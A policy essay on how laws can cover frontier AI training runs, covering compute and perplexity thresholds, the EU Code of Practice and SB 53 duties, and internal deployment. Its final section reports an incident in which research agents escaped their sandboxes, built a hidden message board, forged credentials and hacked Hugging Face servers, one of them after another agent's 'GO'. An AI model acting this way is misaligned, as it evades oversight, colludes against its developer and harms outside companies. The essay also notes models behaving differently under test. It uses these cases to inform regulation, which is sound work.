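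Distillation is harder to deal with. If the 300-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of worked answers and a 30-billion-parameter student trains on them, generating the answers takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP and training the student takes 1.8 × 10^23. The total is less than a tenth of the European threshold, yet the student gains some of what the larger model learned from 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training.

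If a law counted all of the teacher model's training compute toward the student's total, every small company that trained on a few thousand answers from a leading model would count as a frontier developer. It seems better to cover the teacher, which a training rule does even if the model is never released, and to require the teacher's developer to assess any of its own students that approach the teacher's abilities. This does not help when an unrelated developer copies the teacher through its public interface. That developer may be abroad and unknown to the regulator, and its training run may fall well below any sensible compute threshold.

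A count of training compute also misses reasoning at run time, because that reasoning happens after training. If the same 300-billion-parameter model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers a hard question, the answer takes about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. It would take over a billion such answers to match the compute used in the training run. Yet the extra reasoning can let the model solve problems that it would otherwise fail. A developer can't know before training how much reasoning its customers will pay for, so it can't accurately include that reasoning in the count. The practical remedy is to test the finished model with a generous reasoning budget.

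### Lower lines and company-based rules

If a threshold of 10^26 is too high, a legislature can choose a lower one. A threshold of 10^25 would cover the worked example from the first day of training. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews two California bills from December 2026, AB 1 and SB 27. AB 1 has a lower threshold than SB 53, and SB 27 uses 10^25 for an exemption. Thresholds can also differ by subject. Executive Order 14110 set 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, because a specialised model might be dangerous even if it is small.

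A lower compute threshold covers more developers who are new to the field, but it still doesn't account for distillation, run-time reasoning, or better training methods that let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations. backslashN raises this last concern about international agreements that would monitor only very large computing clusters. If a dangerous model needs much less than 10^26 operations, a smaller, unmonitored cluster may be enough to train it.

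Under the company-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, the trigger could be how much a company spends on AI research and development. The company knows this budget before it starts work on any particular model. Once it is covered, the rules can extend to its internal models, security and small experimental runs, and it remains covered even if it develops a more efficient algorithm. Anthropic's models, for example, would be covered however few operations their training took.

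Research spending is a better measure than revenue for deciding which developers training rules should cover. SB 53 reserves its fuller duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing on sale would fall below that threshold even while training a very capable model. But a rule based on AI spending alone could cover a car manufacturer with a large self-driving programme and no general-purpose model, so it would need to specify the kind of research.

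Companies could also game a spending rule by classifying researchers as product engineers or moving a project into a joint venture. The rule would miss a small group that stole a leading company's weights or methods, because the group would have spent very little. A compute threshold would cover that group if it used the methods for a large training run of its own. The two triggers therefore work best if meeting either one is enough to bring a developer under the rules.

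Whether a law joins its tests with "or" or "and" can matter as much as the thresholds. California's vetoed SB 1047 used each in turn. The May 2024 draft covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* one that could be expected to perform as well as such a model did in 2024, so it would have covered later models that reached that performance with less computing. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost test and required a model to exceed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. As computing got cheaper, that version would have exempted more large models.

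California is still working out whom to cover. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape how SB 53 works, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The state's November 2026 recommendations go further, calling for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing through training, development and deployment (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Taken literally, this would avoid the problem of setting a threshold by covering every company, but it would place a considerable burden on anyone training a small model.

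### Tested capabilities

Tests of what a model can do measure what worries people more directly than any count of training operations. They can also catch models that a compute threshold can miss, such as a model distilled from a larger one or a model that reasons for a long time. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations.

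For a duty that begins before training, though, the test comes too late. Legislators could partly solve this by basing the duty on tests of the developer's previous model. If that model can do most of the work of designing a cyberattack, the rules should cover the developer's next large training run from the start. The developer could also test checkpoints during the run. Neither method catches a newcomer whose first model is dangerous.

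A developer can also keep a model's test scores below a threshold by giving it poor tools or too little time, and models that recognise tests may perform differently in them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure as those abilities improve. Capability tests are therefore more useful as an additional way to bring models under the rules than as the only way.

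### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure that lies between compute and capability tests. Perplexity measures how well a pre-trained model predicts text it has not seen, and lower values are better. To calculate it, researchers average the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next, then reverse the logarithm. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the average itself, which they call log-perplexity or loss.

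Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reach some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

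A perplexity threshold would register better algorithms as well as bigger runs. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted lines to OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fixed compute threshold could miss much of such a change if it came from more efficient training. Developers can forecast loss before a run and measure it at every checkpoint, so they would have warning as they approached a limit.

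Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's article that set loss beside a general index of capability:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
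| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was clearly less capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss (text-prediction error), while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in OpenAI's measurements between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

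Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could shift the number by changing how it arranges the training or formats the test. The third is that if pre-training has a ceiling and reinforcement learning doesn't, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Similarly, Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train, and be ready to advance quickly when the limit moved.

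Comparing companies is also difficult. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase, and Anthropic used its own code, so according to oaoage only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and the score look better than it should. Calculating the score per character instead of per token would correct this. A shared test set would make the scores more comparable still, but an outside body would have to keep it secret, or developers could train on it.

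These objections make a strong case against using perplexity as the sole trigger, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to report it. Pachocki's wording allows for other measurements. Kaplan, on behalf of Anthropic, wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. A regulator that received each company's loss curve confidentially would at least see a sudden acceleration like the one in 2026, and could ask what caused it.

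### Harmless models above the line

Any trigger that applies before training will cover some models that turn out to be harmless. A company might spend 2 × 10^25 operations on a model that writes advertising copy and does nothing dangerous. In October 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic and that set a threshold of 10^25 operations. He wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

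For now, the cost of a large training run limits the burden of these rules. At the $2 per chip-hour that the Olmo 3 team assumed, and about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a run of 10^25 operations costs roughly $14 million and one of 10^26 about $140 million. By the same estimate, Olmo 3, which cost $2.75 million, used about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the European threshold. A company that can pay $14 million for one run can afford to keep records of it, but it might not be able to afford a months-long licensing process. A low threshold is therefore easier to justify for light duties than for heavy ones.

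The law can also allow exemptions. Under the EU Act, a developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The LawAI paper discusses a more general version, in which models leave the "frontier" category as regulators come to understand them. American chemicals law works somewhat like this, with extra scrutiny for substances not yet on an official list. Under such a rule for AI, a new advertising model would face the full requirements only until tests showed that it resembled models already known to be safe.

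Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to answer. Our World in Data estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold about every 19 months. A fixed compute threshold that covers only a few of the largest companies today will cover ordinary companies before long. Meanwhile, better methods let dangerous abilities appear in models below the threshold.

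In the 1990s, American export controls defined supercomputers by a threshold measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, leaving the controls ineffective for several years.

The usual answer is to let an agency update the threshold, and the EU Act gives the European Commission that power. In the United States, a normal rule change takes from several months to several years. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts also no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress would need to grant the power explicitly and word the grant carefully. An agency authorized only to change the number of operations could lower 10^26 to 10^25, but it might not be allowed to add a test for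 research spending, distillation or anything else that had come to matter more than compute.

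## Which duties fit the training stage?

A law that covers a developer must also specify what the developer has to do and when. Seven duties recur in laws and proposals, roughly in the order they arise: notifying a regulator, checking the data, assessing risks before the run, testing the model at set points, protecting its weights, keeping records, and setting conditions for stopping. Some are law, others appear only in a voluntary code, and a few are still proposals.

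The EU has the most detailed rules. Article 53 of the AI Act applies to developers of all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. According to a guide by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and developers can choose to sign. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer that doesn't follow the Code or a European standard must show that it has other adequate means of complying.

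The United States has no comparable federal law. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage because a model helps with weapons, commits crimes unsupervised, or escapes control.

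| Duty | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Law: within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | No duty to announce a run |
| Data | Law: copyright policy and public summary. Code: check for tampering | Nothing in SB 53; a separate law requires published documentation |
| Assessment before the run | Code: forecasts of future risk levels | None |
| Tests during the run | Code: light tests at points the developer chooses | Only what the developer's own framework promises |
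| Weights | Law: adequate security. Code: detailed measures | The framework must describe the developer's practices |
| Records | Law: technical documentation. Code: keep it for ten years after release | Keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years |
| Stopping | Code: proceed only if the developer finds the risks acceptable | Only what the developer's own framework promises |

China's rules concentrate on data. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that never reaches the public.

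### Notice to a regulator

A regulator has to know about a training run before it can ask questions about it. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists this duty first among the additional duties for systemic-risk models.

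The developer of the 300-billion-parameter model in the previous section would know from its plans that the run would use 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It would therefore have to give the notice at about the time it committed to the run, although training would not pass 10^25 operations until more than a quarter of the work was done. If it had signed the Code, it would then have four weeks to approve its safety framework, or less if it planned to release the model soon.

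Giving notice of a large training run takes almost no work. The main drawback for the developer is that someone outside the company learns of a project that competitors would like to know about. Under California's SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but the law doesn't require it to tell anyone about the run. The state might first learn of the model from the transparency report the company publishes at release, or from a summary of the risks of internal use.

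### Lawful and checked data

Training data can cause three kinds of problems. It may include pirated books or private records, it may teach the model something dangerous, or someone may have tampered with it to plant a hidden fault.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The policy must cover how they identify and respect owners' reservations of rights against text and data mining. This is one of the few rules that directly restrict what goes into a training run. Developers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content on an official template, so that authors and publishers can find out whether their material is likely to be in it. Free and open-source models are not exempt from either duty.

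A longer, confidential account goes into the technical documentation. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists the required contents, including where the data came from, how the developer cleaned and filtered it, and any steps taken to detect unsuitable sources and biases. A developer could truthfully report that it had made no attempt to remove material on pathogens and still satisfy Annex XI. The Code mentions data filtering as one example of a safety measure a developer might choose, but it requires signatories to check their data for signs of tampering or protect against sabotage in some other way.

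SB 53 has no rule on data, but an older California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data online, according to CalMatters' page about the bill.

China goes further and sets numerical limits. The Interim Measures require developers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, turned these requirements into a procedure. The developer assesses each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The developer then repeats the check on the collected data. People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole dataset, and at least 96% must pass. Automated tools check at least a tenth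 of the dataset, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. A national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

The manual inspection is feasible, since checking 4,000 items at two minutes each takes about 133 hours. It also gives a fairly accurate estimate of common problems. If 4% of the dataset is unacceptable, a sample of this size will usually give a figure within about 0.6 percentage points of that. But the inspection is nearly useless for rare problems. If one document in 100,000 contains useful instructions for making a pathogen, the chance that the sample includes even one of them is about 4%, so a dataset with thousands of such documents could easily pass.

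The Chinese standard was not designed mainly for that danger. Its list of harmful content begins with political offences such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. A legislature worried about pathogens would do better to require a search of the whole dataset for that subject, at least when the developer plans to publish the weights. Automated classifiers can do this, though they also remove some harmless biology text. Such a search may not help with faults that depend on context, like those in the insecure-code experiments.

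### A risk assessment before the run

Before the training run, the developer can still change the data, the size of the model or the release plan without wasting months of computing. An assessment at this stage would include a forecast of what the model might be able to do, based on the planned compute, the expected loss and tests of the developer's previous model. It would also cover whether the developer intended to publish the weights, which safeguards and security measures had to be ready, and by what point in the run.

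Neither the EU nor California requires a risk assessment before training starts. Signatories to the Code promise to assess risks continuously throughout a model's life, but the full four-step process (identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they are not) is due only before the model goes on the market and after certain later changes.

The Code does require some forecasting. A signatory divides each major risk into tiers, defined by what a model can do, and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. It must state its assumptions and can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. In its report on each model, it also describes how it intends to develop that model over the following six months and how later models may differ. An official who read these documents together would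 have a rough idea of what models to expect and when.

California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, contained a stronger version. According to a State Assembly analysis, it would have required developers to put comprehensive safety and security protocols in place before they began training. CFG's proposal that developers guarantee safety in advance is stronger still.

The objection that these assessments would slow research applies mainly if every run needs its own. The Olmo 3 team's four trial runs differed only in their settings, so a single assessment could have covered them all. A sensible rule would require one assessment per series of related runs, and a new one when the scale or method changed materially. That would take a large company some weeks of staff time. A harder problem is that the forecasts may be wrong. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a forecast based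 on pre-training alone would have ranked them in the wrong order. The assessment therefore has to include the developer's plans for reinforcement learning, and it must be checked against tests once the run is under way.

### Tests at set points during the run

A model may acquire a dangerous skill weeks before training ends, while hundreds of employees have access to it and nobody has prepared safeguards. Signatories to the Code must therefore run "lighter-touch" evaluations at "trigger points". A developer can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in who may use the model and which tools it has. If the results look worrying, the developer must test more deeply or carry out the full process.

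The developer chooses its own trigger points, and the Code sets no minimum number, but the developer has to justify them in its framework, which the EU's AI Office can read. The light tests don't have to meet the Code's standards of scientific rigour. The Code requires outside evaluators only for the full assessment, and even then a developer can do without them if the model is no riskier than one already assessed or if a proper search finds nobody qualified. In California, a developer has to test during training only if its published framework promises such tests.

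Computing is a negligible part of the cost of testing a half-trained model. Generating 100 million tokens of test answers with the 300-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 10^19 operations, or one part in 600,000 of the training run. Skilled labour costs more. A half-trained model mostly continues text and follows instructions poorly, so testers need to give it brief extra training before they can test its knowledge. Thorough tests also take time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations in a full assessment, but a developer can test a saved checkpoint while the run continues, so the chips don't have to stand idle.

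Scheduling tests by compute alone would put them at the wrong points in training. Most of the computing in a run may go into pre-training, but the faults that MacDiarmid and colleagues observed appeared during reinforcement learning, as the model learned to cheat, and some survived later safety training. A useful minimum, which no law currently requires, would be one test at the end of pre-training, several during reinforcement learning, and, after safety training, one in which the model works as an agent.

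### Protection of weights

Someone who steals an unreleased model gets it without safeguards, and possibly before the developer knows what it can do. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the buildings and machines that house it. To meet this requirement, signatories to the Code keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the stored copies, set alarms for copying to other devices and limit physical access to data centres. They check the backgrounds of staff who might gain access. They also isolate the model from the rest of their network, because it might try to copy itself out or sabotage the work.

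The measures can grow stricter as the model becomes more capable, so a developer doesn't have to protect a small experiment as strictly as its best model. They end when the developer publishes or deletes the weights, and they don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

Under the Code, each developer names the attackers it means to withstand. These must include at least disloyal insiders and an outside group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. That may be a low bar for the most valuable models. A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations costs about $50 million by the earlier estimate, and a foreign intelligence service could easily spend far more than €1 million to steal the resulting model. The Code does require developers to include any other attackers they expect, so whether it covers stronger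 attackers depends on the company's judgement.

Securing the model weights is probably the most expensive of the seven duties. It requires specialised hardware and a security team, and it slows research because fewer researchers can work with the weights directly. It also protects developers' own investment, so they would pay for much of it without a law.

SB 53 requires only that the framework describe how the company secures unreleased weights. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft results in death or injury. If spies copied a model and kept it for later use, the company would not have to report it as a theft. Under the Code, the company would have to tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in such a breach.

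### Training records

Records address the difficulty described earlier, that a test score can mean different things depending on how the developer trained the model. Annex XI requires developers to document the design of the model and its training process, the main choices and the reasons for them, what they were optimising for, and the computing and energy used. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* can set out most of this in a standard form in its Transparency chapter.

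The Safety and Security chapter adds details of tests and safety measures and an account of the main decisions about risk. Developers keep the documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The drafters explain that developers can't wait until something goes wrong to start documenting, because by the time they learn of a serious incident, the information that would explain it may be scattered or overwritten.

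One item on the list requires the developer to describe the limits of its safety measures in its report to the AI Office. The Code's example is training on examples of bad behaviour in a way that makes later instances harder to detect. An examiner who had read such an admission about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have questioned its near-zero blackmail score.

All of these are descriptions written by the company. Neither Annex XI nor the Code requires a developer to keep the checkpoints, the logs or a copy of the data, which someone would need to check the descriptions. Keeping checkpoints is cheap. If the example model has no weights beyond its 300 billion active ones and stores each in two bytes, one checkpoint takes up 600 gigabytes and a hundred take up 60 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing them for ten years costs about $144,000, or 0.3% of the cost of the run. However,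 each old checkpoint also has to be protected from theft. Keeping the data is legally harder, because it may contain personal information that the developer ought to delete.

The ten years run from the date a model goes on the market, so the rule sets no retention period for a model that the company never releases. SB 53's only retention rule covers the unredacted versions of documents that a developer has published with redactions. China's Interim Measures require a company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data when the authorities inspect it, which depends on the company having kept track of these details.

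### Conditions for stopping

A developer could fulfil the other duties, discover a danger and still not be obliged to act on it. Under the Code, a signatory may go on developing a model, release it or use it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must decide in advance how it will judge this, using measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of what the model can do and safeguards may fail. If the risks are unacceptable or soon will be, it must reduce them and reassess the model before going on.

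This is the strictest rule on training in any of these regimes, and its wording covers development as well as release. Yet the company decides what is acceptable and can set the tiers high. The AI Office sees the company's criteria and reasons, but under the Code the company doesn't need the Office's permission to continue.

California's law, SB 53, is weaker. It requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, but not when deciding whether to continue training. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Under SB 53, a developer that promises to stop training at some point is bound by that promise and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A training run just large enough to fall under the law costs around $140 million, so the maximum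 penalty for one violation is less than 1% of that cost. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a company that reached its own limit in the middle of a run could raise the limit and explain afterwards.

Stopping a run is expensive. If the $50 million run takes 60 days, each day of idle chips costs about $830,000, though a company with other projects can use the chips for those. This is a reason to set the conditions for stopping before the run, when the developer has no nearly finished model to lose. A stronger rule would forbid the developer to relax those conditions during the run, or require it to tell the regulator first. For now, this is only a proposal that a legislature could take up.

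### Mostly documents

A developer could comply with nearly all of these rules without changing how it trains its model. The exceptions are the duty to respect copyright reservations, China's limits on harmful data, and the Code's measures on security and unacceptable risk. The other rules require the developer to write something down and, in most cases, to send it to an official or publish it.

Legislators chose this approach deliberately. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. New York and Illinois followed the same model. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences between New York's RAISE Act and SB 53 as minor but meaningful. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and sets up an oversight office. All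 three states apply their fuller duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, but only New York expressly exempts universities doing academic research (KPMG, 2026).

Illinois made the larger change with SB 315, which requires an independent auditor to check every year whether a company has followed its own framework. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had a strong influence. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction has such a rule. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but its duties on frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety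 Law* (2026).

The case for relying on documents is that nobody yet knows which training methods work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The experiments described earlier support this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also sees an emerging political consensus around published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state regulation, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that take the same approach.

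### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about disclosing their training methods. A rival that learned which data mixture or reward scheme produced a leading model could save months of experiments. A list of training data sources can also help authors who want to sue.

Disclosure rules usually give different readers different amounts of detail. In the EU, the public gets a summary of the training content, while authorities can request the technical documentation but must keep it confidential. Businesses that build on a model get documentation meant to explain its abilities and limits without revealing trade secrets. Signatories to the Code send the AI Office their full model reports and, if publication is needed to deal with the risks, publish shorter versions. In California, a developer may remove trade secrets from a published document if it describes what kind of material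 it removed and why. The state's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports or to summaries of the risks of internal use.

This works well against competitors but less well against spies. The Code requires reports on new architectures that greatly improve efficiency and on newly discovered ways to make models more capable. An office that held such reports from every leading company would be an attractive target. That risk is a reason to keep the most detailed records at the developer, where officials can consult them, but not a reason to have no records. The Code already takes this approach in part, since the model report contains only a high-level description of the architecture and developers supply the detailed one when the AI Office asks.

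Under SB 53, the company decides what counts as a secret and redacts it. A reader can see that a passage is missing but can't judge whether the reason is genuine. The company must keep the unredacted original for five years, but this helps only if someone with the power to demand it has a reason to ask.

### Whether paperwork makes models safer

The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, lists New York's law among the state measures that it thinks would bury AI in "mountains of paperwork". People who want stricter rules have a similar complaint. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten selected principles for governing frontier AI, finds only partial or vague agreement, and asks whether a law centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. The largest companies were already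 publishing much of this material. In describing its SB 53 framework, Anthropic wrote that the law made mandatory what it and other laboratories had been doing voluntarily.

Turning a voluntary practice into a duty still has some effect. A company under commercial pressure can abandon a voluntary policy without explanation. SB 53 requires it to publish the change and give a reason, and it faces penalties if it breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about it. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the state, and the law protects them from retaliation. The burden falls on few companies. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the European Code write that they had expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

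Documents also give legislators evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* describes the Californian approach as one in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check those disclosures. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

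The critics are right that a document has no effect on a model unless it changes somebody's decision. A forecast is useful if it leads the company to finish its security work before the model becomes dangerous, and a record of safety training is useful if an evaluator picks different tests after reading it. Of the existing rules, the Code comes closest to tying documents to decisions, because a signatory has to assess the risks and then justify going ahead. Illinois's audits will check whether companies keep the promises in their frameworks, but a company that promises little will find them easy to pass.

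## What rules should apply to a model used only inside the company that built it?

OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1, or IM1, and describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the break-in. Many of the duties described so far apply in full only when a model goes on the market, so they would never have applied in full to IM1.

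### From a training run to another company's servers

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many sandboxes were supposed to block internet access and contact between agents, but the agents in them could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and agents came to use the store as an unofficial message board. Two weeks later an agent found a way to make Artifactory send internet requests for it, and by 26 June agents had administrator access to the store.

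An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled the outage the agents caused on 4 July did not learn why the message board mattered. They rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the board, and resumed security testing.

The test was ExploitGym, in which agents must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do at their best. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. By 8 July, IM1 agents stuck on such tasks had built a new message board, and 93% of the tasks discussed there were among those 198. The agents then looked for solutions on other companies' computers. On 10 July one of them found and shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed. Over the following days, agents used stolen credentials together with previously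 unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

Most of the agents already had the right answer. They had read the benchmark's public code and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version did not. Some agents declined to take part. One other recognised that attacking a real company was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board.

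Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the models that the public downloads. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, 68 days after the first note in Artifactory, and OpenAI connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

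The first escapes in this case happened during training, so a use-based rule would have missed nearly two months of warnings even if it counted testing the finished model as a use. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to IM1, it found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the infrastructure had both become more common as the run went on. It thinks training may have reinforced the probing.

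### Why SB 53 did not clearly require a report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term the New York and Illinois laws define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the definition's four categories. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe as the law defines it. Those three don't apply to the Hugging Face incident, because nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited.

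The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public knew little about the agents' methods. They thought the agents might have used every available means without trying to hide anything. OpenAI's August account makes deception more plausible because it describes agents forging administrator credentials. The condition about tests is arguably met too, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking skills, not deception of OpenAI.

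Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to settle. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen. Both occurred here on a small scale, and OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". A regulator could argue that this shows increased risk. OpenAI could answer that the incident came nowhere near causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and that most improvements in a model's abilities increase risk to some degree. The company would also have to check that the model was above the law's compute threshold, and settle all this within the 15-day reporting deadline.

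OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily and arranged an outside investigation. A less forthcoming company might have said nothing, leaving Hugging Face to guess who had attacked it. Even a mandatory report would have needed to state only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on how much the government or the public would learn from an incident. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures could all qualify even if nobody was hurt. Models cheat in tests so often that an agency could receive too many trivial reports to handle. They suggest that companies send most of this information periodically, with incidents grouped and anonymised, and reserve urgent reports for the worst cases. A narrower rule might require a report when an agent gains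 access to a system outside its authorised environment. Investigators can establish that from logs without deciding whether the agent was deceptive, and the rule would have covered the internet access on 26 May.

### When a model counts as deployed

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps its model to itself never has to publish a transparency report about it. The largest developers must still send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the statute never defines the "extensive" internal use that requires a risk review. "Extensive" could depend on the number of employees, the length of time or how heavily the company relies on the model. IM1 was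 still in training and testing, and might not have qualified under any of these measures.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, has a larger gap. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they comply with an evaluation programme, but it defines deployment as releasing the model outside the developer's custody. The prohibition, which is the bill's means of enforcement, would therefore never apply to a model the developer did not release. Developers would still have to hand over such a model's code, training data and weights on request, but officials would have to know the model existed before they could ask.

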